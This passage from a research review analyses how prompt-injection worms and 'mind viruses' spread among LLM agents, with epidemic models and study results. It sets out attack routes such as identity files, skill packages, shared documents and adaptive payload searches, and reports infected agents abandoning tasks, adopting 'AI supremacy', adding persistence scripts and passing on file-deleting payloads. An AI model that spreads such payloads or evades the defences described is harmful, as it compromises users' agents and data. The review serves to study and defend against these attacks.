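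2. If they do, the agent takes the image that caused them, or a harmless image from its records, and alters it until the search ranks it slightly above the payload.
3. The agent puts this "cure" in its album, from which it passes to other agents in ordinary chats.
4. An infected agent that receives the cure retrieves it in place of the payload and goes back to normal. A clean agent that holds it resists infection until the cure drops out of its album.

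Recovery now depends on contact, so it gets faster as more agents have the cure. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that an agent with the cure converts an infected one when they chat, and $\eta$ the chance that an infected agent converts a cured one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the infected share goes to zero if $\epsilon > \eta$. The proof assumes that chat histories are endless and that agents never lose an image on their own.

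They tested the method on the Agent Smith system with 128 agents, four of them the defender's. After 50 rounds at most 3.13% of agents were infected, compared with more than 93% without the defence. But the cure can't start to spread until the payload has reached one of the defender's agents. The infected share first peaked at between 55% and 78%, and by round 32 between 84% and 92% of agents had been infected at some point. With 16 defending agents, the peak fell to about 40%. The low final share is a good result if the infection only makes agents say something embarrassing, but if each infected agent leaks its user's mail once, most of the damage happens before the cure arrives.

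Wu, Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who had obtained the cure and, at round 65, used it to make a new payload that the search ranked above the cure. This caused a second wave with a lower peak, probably because the cure already scored highly and was hard to outrank. They argue that the defender has the easier task, since a cure only has to rank highly, while a payload must also make the model misbehave. If they are right, a cure exists for every payload, but agents can still catch each new payload before its cure reaches them.

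Cowpox has other limits, several of which its inventors list. The agents tend to keep talking about the one or two images that serve as cures, and lost information isn't recovered. All the tests used one simulated environment. The method also requires a defender to release a self-spreading input into agents that other people control. That would be hard to justify when a defender controls only a few agents and the rest are assistants that belong to strangers.

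Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, criticise Cowpox for making agents alike. They argue that if every agent retrieves the cure, the defence has replaced one fixation with another. In their alternative, each agent checks itself before a real chat by privately simulating conversations between several invented characters. A clean agent's characters pick different images and say different things, whereas an infected agent's characters keep returning to the payload. If both the images and the text vary too little, the software treats the agent as infected. If the agent's behaviour has just changed sharply, the software removes the latest image. Otherwise it splits the album in half, tests each half and repeats until it finds the payload.

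In the same kind of simulation with 128 agents, Ma and colleagues' method kept the share of agents ever infected to at most 5.47%, or seven agents, when the attacker had started with four. With Cowpox, nearly 100% of agents were often infected at some point in their tests. Their method did far better because it raises the recovery rate in every agent from the first round, but it has to run in every agent. In the tests they report in detail, it also flagged about 6.67% of clean agents as infected.

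Both defences work on Agent Smith's image payload, mostly in tests with the same old LLaVA model. Ma and colleagues' test checks whether an agent has become repetitive, which suits a payload built to crowd out all other memories. An email assistant that writes normal replies and quotes one extra paragraph would show little loss of variety. The two papers show that $\gamma$ can be raised a great deal in one setting, but neither tested a text worm in an email system.

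### Contacts that are not random

In Agent Smith, each agent meets one random partner per round. Real agents vary widely in how many others they contact, and some write to many at once. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade on financial markets, uses a simpler model of the first stage of a spread. Each infected agent has $k$ chances to infect another, each with probability $p$, and the spread can take off only if $kp$ is above one. Cutting $p$ to a tenth leaves $kp$ unchanged if $k$ grows tenfold. On a forum where every agent reads every post, $k$ is the number of agents minus one, and $kp$ was above one for even the most resistant AI model in the study once there were more than ten agents.

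Adding connections doesn't always make it easier for a jailbreak to spread. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) proves that the threshold is the same for any network if all agents are equally susceptible and each sender divides a fixed total amount of communication among its recipients. A sender with more recipients then has a weaker link to each. Capping the total number of messages an agent sends therefore controls the threshold more directly than restricting whom it may write to. The size of a particular outbreak can still depend on the network's layout.

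Where agents do not divide a fixed budget, those with many contacts dominate. For a network with contact matrix $A$, in which an entry is 1 if two agents are in contact and 0 otherwise, *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the condition for dying out as

$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma} < \frac{1}{\lambda_1}$$

where $\beta$ is now the transmission rate along each link and $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$, a number that rises with the contacts of the best-connected agents. If one agent exchanges messages with 10,000 others who have no contact among themselves, $\lambda_1$ is 100, and $\beta$ has to be below a hundredth of $\gamma$. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey, describes the extreme case, a class of idealised networks with a few enormously connected members, where the threshold vanishes and any transmission rate can sustain an epidemic.

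These results apply less neatly to email, where contact can run one way. According to *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks* (2025), few researchers have studied such networks, and the eigenvalue formula gives only a lower bound on the true threshold, so a spread somewhat above that bound may still die out. A newsletter account, for example, may write to 10,000 people and read none of their replies. It could infect many of them once, but the infection couldn't return to it and go out again. A shared support mailbox that both reads and answers thousands of people's emails is a more dangerous hub, so an operator who can run strict checks on only a few agents should start with mailboxes like this.

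Uneven contacts also mean that operators can't judge their safety in isolation. Suppose an infected assistant at one company infects on average 0.7 colleagues' assistants and 0.5 assistants at a partner company, and the same is true of the partner's assistants. Within either company alone the worm would die out, but across both, each infected assistant infects 1.2 others, so the worm spreads. For groups that differ, Wu, Ying and colleagues put such numbers in a matrix with one row and one column per group and take its largest eigenvalue as $R_0$.

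*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) works through a matrix of this kind with invented values. One group of agents can write to shared memory or send messages, and the other is more isolated but reads some of what the first group produces. After the defender isolates messages, quarantines imported files and removes infections faster, the largest eigenvalue is 0.381, although infection can still pass within each group and between them. The controls only have to bring this eigenvalue below one, so a defender can leave some routes open.

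Wu, Ying and colleagues warn that $R_0$ can't be calculated from a benchmark that tests only one step, such as one that measures how often a model obeys a planted instruction. An operator also needs to measure how many messages an infected agent sends to others and how long it stays infected, and both vary between deployments.

### Rates and payloads that change

Gu and colleagues treat $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as constants but acknowledge that both may change from round to round. An experiment with shorter albums suggests that $\gamma$ can fall as a spread grows. An agent receives an image in half of the rounds, so while the payload is rare it should leave an album of ten after about 20 rounds ($\gamma \approx 0.05$) and an album of two after about four ($\gamma \approx 0.25$). With the shorter album, the equation predicts that at most half the agents stay infected, even if every contact transmits.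 In the simulation, however, the shorter album only slowed the spread. In one typical setting, 90% of agents were simultaneously producing the harmful sentence by about round 23, compared with round 18 for the longer album. This is probably because once most agents are infected, most arriving images are copies of the payload, so an agent that loses one soon gets another. Memory clearing therefore works much better early in a spread than late, unless the operator clears all the agents together.

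An average $\beta$ can also hide large differences between payloads, which matter because a worm sends much the same text to every agent. Suppose that a filter blocks every copy of six payloads out of ten and no copies of the other four. On a benchmark it blocks 60%, enough in the worked example to end the spread. But only the worms carrying the six blocked payloads stop. The other four spread as if there were no filter, each settling at a level where 60% of the agents are infected. A defender therefore needs to know the transmission rate of the worst payload that an attacker is likely to find.

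The same reasoning applies to models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* observes that a system in which every agent runs on the same model loses the variation in $p$ that would otherwise slow a spread. However, variety is a weak defence if the attacker prepares for it. Gu and colleagues ran half of their agents on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, and optimised the image against both. Almost all the agents of both kinds became infected.

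Finally, the equation assumes that the tenth copy of a payload is as infectious as the first. *AgentWorm* found that text became less effective as successive agents rewrote it, while a link or an installable file reached every agent intact. Rewriting can also help the attacker, as it did when Xiao's reworded payloads spread and the originals did not. If models produce many slightly different versions, the ones that copy best will make up a growing share. A transmission rate measured at the first step could then underestimate how well those versions spread, even if it is too high for most of the others.

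## How readily current models catch and pass on such messages

A defender needs to know how often current models take up a payload and pass it on to tell which side of the epidemic threshold a system is on. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree, but they used different models and payloads, and they got similar results where their tests were similar. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, call self-spreading ideas among agents a "real but currently limited risk". In *AgentWorm*, a worm succeeded in 63% of trials against a widely used agent framework.

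### A persuader among coding agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. In Morris II, the email client stored and retrieved the payload automatically, but with a mind virus, one agent has to persuade the next. Because the idea can be harmless, the researchers could compare harmful and harmless payloads.

In their first experiment, six agents shared a workspace and a queue of programming tasks, and each had 30 turns. Five had ordinary instructions. The sixth had the payload in its system prompt and could only send direct messages. In one network layout it could message all five others, while in the other it could message only one, which could message the rest. To find effective payloads, the researchers had a language model rewrite them over about nine generations and kept the versions that spread best.

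Each agent had a memory file. At the end, the software warned the five ordinary agents that it was about to wipe their context, and gave them one more turn to write down what mattered to them. Another model then scored each file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if it scored 3, meaning its file clearly advocated the idea. This is a strict test of whether an agent adopted an idea, but it doesn't check whether the agent passed the idea on. It can also miss agents that write poor notes. DeepSeek V3.2 scored low on one harmless idea mainly because it never wrote to its memory.

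Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were fairly harmless. The harmful ones were the global dominance of one country and "AI supremacy", the dominance of AI systems over humans. When the first agent could reach all the others, AI supremacy infected DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune. The harmless ideas spread much more widely, including among models that rejected the harmful ones.

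Haiku's immunity is better established than that of Sonnet and GPT-5.4, because the researchers tried to develop harmful payloads against Haiku directly and always failed. They developed the payloads against Gemini 3 Flash instead, so the ones Sonnet and GPT-5.4 resisted were tuned to a different model. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Few agents became infected in the layout with a single contact, because the contact seldom passed the idea on. This result may partly reflect how the researchers selected the payloads, which had developed in the other layout, where spreading never required a second hop.

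Infected Gemini agents stopped their programming work, wrote manifestos and added scripts that would bring the message back later. They also often discussed converting or excluding agents that had not joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent commands to the service that holds settings for its cloud server, but this had no effect.

### Chains of agents whose context is wiped

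The second experiment tested whether a payload could survive many hops. Agents met in pairs for ten turns each, and each agent had its own isolated computer. The software wiped their contexts afterwards, so a payload could last only in files. One of these was an identity file, which described the agent's character and goals. The agent could edit this file, and the software added it to the system prompt at the start of every session. Papadopoulos and colleagues copied this arrangement from OpenClaw.

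1. The researchers put the payload in the first agent's identity file.
2. That agent met $N$ clean agents in $N$ separate sessions.
3. A judge model decided which of them were now infected. For most tests this meant that their files contained the payload's content and directions likely to make them spread it.
4. The infected agents shared the next $N$ sessions between them, each meeting new clean agents.
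5. The researchers repeated this for up to ten hops, or until no agent was infected.

The share of clean agents infected at each hop is an estimate of $p$, the chance that one meeting transmits the payload. If $p$ stays steady, the infection tends to grow when each infected agent meets more than $1/p$ others, which is the same threshold as $kp > 1$.

Ideas often changed as they passed between agents. To measure this, the researchers asked infected agents questions designed to bring out the original idea. With some payloads, the infection rate held up over ten hops while the scores on these questions fell, so the agents were still spreading a message, but not the original idea. A message about America's dominance turned into one about the processors and operating system that the agents ran on. In a message about AI welfare, the claims about rights disappeared and only a ritual of recognising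 other agents remained. Agents retold the message in their own words, usually in a form they found more acceptable. They also merged it with the default identity file, which many were reluctant to overwrite.

The payloads that kept their content told agents to copy at least part of the text exactly, which also makes them easier for an updated filter to catch.

The researchers then tried payloads that demanded an action. Four told the agent to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, alter a programming tool so that it secretly marked the user's files, delete files from the user's home directory, or run an installation script from an unknown source. The search found a version of each that spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. After a small drop at the second hop, the infection rates stayed almost constant. A fifth payload, which stole secrets, never spread among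 Haiku agents but had some success with Gemini.

Haiku, which had rejected every openly harmful ideology, passed on an instruction to delete a user's files that was presented as routine tidying. GPT-5.4 had also been immune to AI supremacy, yet it was about as susceptible to the action payloads as Haiku. A model's resistance to messages that sound sinister is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to harmful requests that sound like maintenance.

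Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action payloads too. Even when the researchers put a payload in its identity file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant but became less so when its identity file was empty. Newer and more capable models tended to be more resistant, but GPT-5.4 was an exception.

Infection also depended on where an agent had saved the payload.

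| Where the infected agent held the payload | Share of later attempts | New agent infected | Infected agent failed to pass it on | New agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file, placed there by the researchers | First hop only | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file, written by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that had saved the payload in an ordinary file often overlooked it or didn't act on it when they woke. Weighting the lower two rows by their shares gives a transmission rate of about 50%, so an infected agent would need to meet just over two others for the infection to grow.

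Zha and Wang report what looks like the opposite pattern, but they compared different things. In the three agent frameworks they studied, models obeyed planted text more often when the software loaded it as part of the user's message than when it loaded it into the system prompt. They describe the rates only as "high" and "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown. Software loads text into both of these places automatically, whereas Papadopoulos and colleagues compared an automatically loaded file with files that the agent had to open itself. Both results suggest that operators should first protect whatever the software loads automatically. Zha and Wang found 31 such places that an agent could write to, 26 of them in the user's message.

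The 50% transmission rate was measured under conditions that favoured the payload, since most agents woke with nothing to do and another agent to talk to. When the researchers gave them programming tasks, infected agents often kept to the work and failed to spread the message. Infection also fell sharply when the prompt described the meeting as part of a social network, because the agents became more suspicious. Giving an agent a detailed personality didn't reliably protect it, and an empty identity file made it more vulnerable.

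A longer test of 20 hops supports the worry that copying can select for more infectious versions. Some altered payloads survived to the end, and in tests on new agents, some surviving versions infected more of them than the original had. The researchers wiped every file except the identity file between hops, so the payload had to survive there. This made changes easier to trace but is unlike normal use.

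### A warning in the system prompt

The simplest defence Papadopoulos and colleagues tested was a short warning at the end of the default identity file that some other agents carried self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. They didn't refine the warning after the first draft. With it in place, none of the action payloads spread. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the payload from its identity file.

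The researchers then repeated their search against Haiku agents that had the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 payloads, none had spread beyond one hop. Only one payload could confidently be said to spread even that far, and it did so about 5% of the time. Occasionally an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the request on. In such a case, the warning would end an outbreak but not protect that agent's user.

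The warning probably worked because it described an explicit instruction to spread the payload, which every successful payload the researchers found needed. Payloads that spread without such an instruction could get past it. For example, OpenAI's simulated request for a reply in Spanish with the original quoted would not obviously match the warning's description. The researchers also say that a stronger jailbreak might make a model ignore its system prompt, and they ran the search against the warning only on Haiku. The warning was also in a file the agent could edit, so an operator would do better to put it somewhere the agent can't write.

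Sonnet 4.6 behaved as if it always had the warning. When the researchers ran a similar search against it with an empty identity file, they could barely get the first agent to accept a payload. They think Sonnet and the stronger Claude models have learned to treat self-spreading instructions as harmful in general. If so, a developer could train the warning's effect into a model, and operators would not have to add the warning themselves.

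### A worm in a production framework

*AgentWorm* tested its attack on OpenClaw's unmodified code on a private network. The goal was to get the payload into AGENTS.md, OpenClaw's main instruction file. In a simulated group chat, the first infected agent sent its target a link to a web page, recommended a skill package (downloadable instructions that give an agent a new ability), or pasted the attack instructions into a message.

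The researchers combined each route with three payloads. One collected information about the computer, one wasted its computing power, and one made the agent fetch new instructions from the attacker's website at every start. They ran 50 trials of each combination on each of five models, or 2,250 in all. A trial succeeded only if the target saved the payload, carried out the payload's task after a restart, and then passed the payload on while answering an ordinary message in a new channel.

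| Model | Web link | Skill package | Pasted instructions | All routes | All routes, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 46% |

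The attacker needs to send only one message, but the infected agent could try each target up to three times, with up to eight turns of conversation per attempt. The average success rate on the first attempt was 46%. Repeated attempts raised the success rate most against DeepSeek-V3.2 and least against GLM-5. An email assistant that receives one message from a stranger faces a risk closer to the first-attempt rate, while an agent in a busy group chat may face many attempts.

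Skill packages were the most successful route overall. However, the researchers had installed the packages in advance, so the 82% probably measures how readily a model follows the set-up instructions of a package it already has, not whether it would agree to install an unfamiliar one.

The three payloads had fairly similar average success rates, at 69%, 62% and 57%, and according to the paper, success did not depend on the payload's content. But individual models showed large differences between payloads. When the attacker pasted instructions into a message, the information-gathering payload succeeded against GLM-5 in 62% of trials, and the one that took commands from a website succeeded in 16%.

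Kimi-K2.5 was the most resistant model, partly because it rechecked commands before running them. It saved the payload in 65% of trials but carried out the task in only 48%. Even so, it passed the payload on in 55%, because spreading required only an ordinary chat message. The researchers call agents that spread a payload without running it "asymptomatic carriers". An operator who looks only for suspicious commands would miss them.

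Without human intervention, no model removed the payload once it had saved it. In all 90 further trials, the payload was still in the file after five restarts. In chains of up to five hops, payloads in skill packages lasted 4.8 hops on average, compared with 4.1 for links and 3.0 for pasted text.

Other frameworks share OpenClaw's weakness. The researchers adapted the skill-package attack to Hermes Agent, an independent framework, and it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. Hermes scans packages for dangerous commands and blocked the original versions every time, but reworded ones passed. In separate work, Zha and Wang got a payload to make three hops across different frameworks without adapting it to each. Without training any model, they used one to write payloads, a second to summarise and paraphrase them as agents would, and a third to judge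 whether the result still worked.

### Why the two results differ

The choice of models explains much of the difference between the two studies' conclusions. *AgentWorm* tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Only DeepSeek V3.2 appears in both studies, and it was vulnerable in both. Results also varied more between models within each study than the conclusions differ between the studies. In *AgentWorm*, the same worm succeeded about twice as often on Minimax-M2.5 as on Kimi-K2.5, while Papadopoulos and colleagues found complete immunity in Sonnet 4.6 and stable spread in Haiku 4.5.

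The payloads matter as well. The harmful ideologies that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested were plainly harmful, whereas AgentWorm's payloads looked like instructions for setting up an agent. AgentWorm is best compared with their action payloads, which also looked like routine procedure and infected roughly half of the agents they reached. That is close to AgentWorm's rate of 46% on the first attempt, though the two tests defined success differently.

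The short warning stopped every action payload in one study, but even AgentWorm's most specific warning cut the attack's success rate by less than half. AgentWorm's warnings told the agent to distrust outside content and not to change its own configuration when a message asked it to, but they didn't describe a request to pass something on. When these warnings failed, the model had often read the warning and the payload in the same file, given them equal authority and followed the payload because its steps were more concrete. A warning about self-spreading requests may work better, but Haiku may also be better at obeying warnings than the models AgentWorm used. Neither study tested the other's warning, though this would be easy to do.

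Papadopoulos and colleagues base their verdict partly on the effectiveness of such warnings. That effectiveness is a good reason to add a warning, but weaker evidence that agents are safe today. AgentWorm reports that 55% of 393 published identity files for OpenClaw agents contained no security instructions. Fewer than five had a rule protecting the agent's configuration, and by another count in the same paper none did.

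Another reason they give is that a harmful mind virus has to jailbreak the model, so developers' existing work against jailbreaks will help. This fits the ideologies, which stronger models recognised and refused, better than it fits the action payloads. In AgentWorm's transcripts, the target reasoned that the message was a legitimate update, so nothing prompted it to refuse.

They also argue that effective payloads are expensive to make and may not work on other models. AgentWorm's researchers used fixed templates on all five of their models, which suggests that payloads for weakly defended models are cheap to make. The argument holds up better for stronger models, and a later study measured the cost.

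### Newer models and shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants never contacted one another and only read and wrote documents for their users, who then shared them. One document contained a payload at the start. To spread, the payload had to enter an assistant's memory, influence a later, unrelated writing task, and end up in a new document that another person's assistant read.

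Assistants tend to shorten and reword what they remember, so a payload that relied on memory alone got weaker at each hop. In the main experiments the attacker therefore ran a web service. An infected assistant had to remember only the attacker's goal and the instruction to send each new document to the service, which inserted a clean copy of the payload. Letting agents contact only approved websites would stop this version of the attack.

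The researchers developed a payload for each model on 12 simulated workplaces and households, then froze it. They tested it on 36 others, each with 3 to 12 people, with goals not used in development. The goals ranged from recording a false preference for a soft drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software. In the table, an assistant counts as having taken up the goal if the goal was in its memory.

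| Model | Assistants that took up the goal | Chains that reached a second assistant | Chains that reached a fourth | Chance of continuing at each hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 0.98 |

The last column comes from a formula for the share of runs that reach at least hop $h$,

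$$S(h) = S(1)\,p^{\,h-1}$$

where $S(1)$ is the share in which the original document infected anyone, and $p$ is the chance that a chain goes on for another hop. Many simulations ended while the payload was still spreading, and the researchers corrected their estimates of $p$ for this. At Luna's rate, half of the surviving chains die out every two hops, while DeepSeek's hardly ever do. This $p$ describes the deepest chain in a run, so it isn't the chance that one contact transmits the payload.

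In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three infected documents at the start, the payload reached 60% to 80% of the Luna assistants and 90% to 100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assistants infected early on each went on to infect an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, which is above the threshold.

Most clean assistants escaped infection only because they didn't come across an infected document. An assistant that read one adopted its goal 69% of the time if it ran on Luna and every time if it ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A few heavily shared documents caused much of the spread. In one run, a single document caused 22 of the 30 infections over 41 time steps. Clearing the assistants' memories would not have ended that outbreak unless operators also found and cleaned the document.

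Luna's 69% rate for one selected payload is far above the average of about 3% that OpenAI reported for indirect attacks on the model, as one would expect if an attacker keeps only what works. But the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because some of the goals here were harmless preferences, which a model may be less likely to reject. The researchers also tested Luna with OpenClaw's default settings, without the protections that OpenAI builds into its own products.

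Finding that payload for Luna took 4,002 test runs. The researchers stopped testing Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. By then, about 20% of chains were reaching a second assistant, and Luna had looked similarly resistant at that stage. The researchers conclude that stronger models make an attack more expensive but don't rule it out. That seems right for Luna, but it is still a guess for Grok. An attacker needs to pay for this search only once per model, since the same template then works with new goals and new victims.

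Xiao's small test on even newer models also found large differences between models from the same company. GPT-6 Luna passed on some payloads, while GPT-6.1 Sol passed on none. Operators often choose smaller models for routine work such as sorting email because they cost less, so most of the agents people use may be less resistant than the developer's best model.

### Spread outside the laboratory

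Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for mind viruses on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They started with about 1.4 million posts, collected up to 18 March 2026, and removed about half because they belonged to one spam campaign. Searching the rest for phrases such as requests to repost left about 35,000. A language model classified around 2,000 of these, from about 400 accounts, as attempts to start something resembling a mind virus. The researchers then looked for other posts that shared links, wording or meaning with these attempts.

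They found many attempts but no clear case of one agent infecting another that then infected a third. The most prominent was a request that agents post in a particular forum and repeat the request in all their future posts. Seven accounts that posted at matching intervals produced most of the traffic. Some other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did.

Crustafarianism, a mock religion, came closest to actually spreading. Its posts offered an installation command that overwrote the agent's identity file, and activity continued for a while after the main account slowed down. But other agents made fewer than ten posts containing the command. The religion was also popular with people, so some of the activity may have come from human owners who had read about it.

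To see why spread was so hard, the researchers built a small imitation of Moltbook and searched there for posts that would spread. Some posts infected a first agent, but none spread to a second. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and when an infected agent wrote its own post, it mixed the payload with other material it had read. The only partial success was a post that got agents to run a script, which replaced their identity file without the model having to copy anything. It infected about 60% of Gemini 3 Flash agents and 5% of GPT-5.4 agents, but failed on Haiku 4.5.

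Attackers are trying injections on real agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a January 2026 assessment that found, within 72 hours, 506 Moltbook posts containing injections aimed at AI readers. These posts aren't evidence that agents passed the injections on.

The search of Moltbook could find only payloads with explicit requests to be spread, and only on one public site. An outbreak among private mailboxes or a company's shared documents would leave no public record. Moltbook may also be a poor place to look for a worm. Any post there can reach any agent, so, as Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, an attacker can flood the site with automated posts instead. A self-spreading payload is more useful where the attacker can reach only one agent directly, as in a company where a single assistant reads outside email and others have the permissions the attacker wants.

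## Whether the defences hold when attackers adapt to them

Developers usually measure a defence by replaying a fixed collection of known attacks, which overstates the protection. If $s(a)$ is the chance that attack $a$ works, a test on a collection $D$ gives the average

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{a \in D} s(a)$$

An attacker can try many things and keep the best, so the relevant number is

$$\max_{a \in A} s(a)$$

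where $A$ is everything the attacker could write. The average can be close to zero while the maximum is close to one. Collections also age. An attack usually enters one because it worked on some earlier model, and developers often train new defences on the same attacks or on close relatives of them.

Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how the system works. This is realistic for most agents, because an attacker can install OpenClaw, or subscribe to the same email assistant as the victim, and test attacks on it.

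Attackers have more reason to search for a jailbreak that spreads, because a single search can compromise many agents. The Luna payload in *Share-Borne AI Virus* took 4,002 test runs to develop. That is a lot of work to take over one assistant, but if the payload went on to infect 1,000, it would come to about four runs per assistant. The victims' own services produce the copies, so spreading the payload takes no further effort from the attacker.

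### Twelve defences retested

The largest test of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using methods chosen to suit each one. Three of the defences add wording or markers to the prompt, three train the model on collected attacks, four are separate detectors, and two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The attackers were programs that revised each attempt after seeing how the defended system responded and, for most of the defences against prompt injection, people as well.

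Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to carry out a user's task and reads something that contains the attacker's text. They used 80 scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal, and allowed the program up to 800 tries per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The fixed attack is a single template from the benchmark, and the median number of tries excludes scenarios that the program never broke.

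| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | Median tries | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Median tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (markers in the prompt) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Sandwiching (user's request repeated) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
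| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

GPT-5 Mini has no column for the fixed attack because that attack failed in every scenario, even when the model had no added defence. A developer who tested only with the fixed attack would have concluded that any of the seven products gave perfect protection. Against the adaptive attack, Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to about half, while PromptGuard made no difference. Mia and colleagues recommend this comparison with the undefended model because a defence should be judged by how much it adds to the model's own resistance.

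Training on a fixed set of attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injections. Its developers had reported that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, the adaptive attack succeeded 100% of the time.

MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack program beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without any information about how it worked and in 95% once it had the full design, so persistence accounted for most of its success.

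Many successful payloads read like routine office messages and showed no obvious sign of overriding the user, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of ordinary mail. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either.

Each percentage is the share of scenarios in which a search of up to 800 tries found a payload that worked, not a transmission rate. Each payload only had to work for one combination of model, defence and task. The fixed attack used one template for every scenario, so part of the gap between the columns comes from the number of tries. None of the payloads had to copy itself or work in a second mailbox. The study is therefore strong evidence that a determined attacker can infect a first agent, but much weaker evidence that the infection would spread from there.

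Nasr and colleagues also left out CaMeL and similar designs. The model in these designs plans its steps before it reads any untrusted text, so the attack would have failed by design in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. Still, the omission supports the third view, because these are the one group of defences that a better-worded payload does not defeat.

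### What human attackers and newer programs found

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 entrants. Its 40 challenges, built from AgentDojo, covered ten models and five defences. Entrants did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls and try again. According to the paper, they beat every challenge. At least one entrant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the program had also attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

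Most individual submissions failed. With MELON in place, between 1% and 2.4% of submissions worked against GPT-5, depending on how much reasoning the model did. In another scenario, the listed rate for GPT-5 is 0.0%, with or without a detector. That is consistent with the claim of complete success only if a few successes were rounded down to zero or the main count used a looser rule. The contest required the agent to finish the user's task as well, and the main results did not. A 1% success rate is less reassuring for a worm than for someone who receives one malicious email, because the worm's attacker needs only the one submission in a hundred that works.

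By contrast, every attempt failed in the public challenge that Willison described, possibly because that assistant ran on a newer model and had explicit rules against obeying emails. Neither contest required attackers to write a payload that spreads.

Adaptive attacks have also beaten filters for harmful content. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) tried to simplify the problem by blocking only help with making bombs. Its five classifiers all did well on a fixed set of jailbreaks, but an attack adapted to them got past every one. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers did far better and held up through thousands of hours of human attacks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) then reported a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against those classifiers and also beat GPT-5's input classifier. A defence that withstands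 human attackers may therefore still fail against an automated attack, and Nasr's contest showed that people can beat defences that withstand automated attacks.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested eight defences on two types of agent and reached the conclusion in its title. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed payloads can't adapt to a particular agent's defences, and they propose an attack that uses feedback to improve its payloads step by step. The program that Nasr and colleagues used also receives feedback, in the form of its earlier attempts and their scores.

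### A payload that survives rewriting

Few adaptive tests have used payloads that spread. One tested prompt rewriting, in which another model rewords each message before the agent reads it. This should work well against a worm, because the payload has to survive a new rewording at every hop.

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Infecting LLM Agents via Generalizable Adversarial Attack*, studied groups of agents that repeatedly exchange messages to complete a task. Only one agent receives the attacker's text directly, so the text can compromise the whole group only if each agent that reads it is very likely to repeat it, whatever else its memory contains. Yu and colleagues developed an automated search for such text. The text it found spread across large collections of models and got past a rewriting defence.

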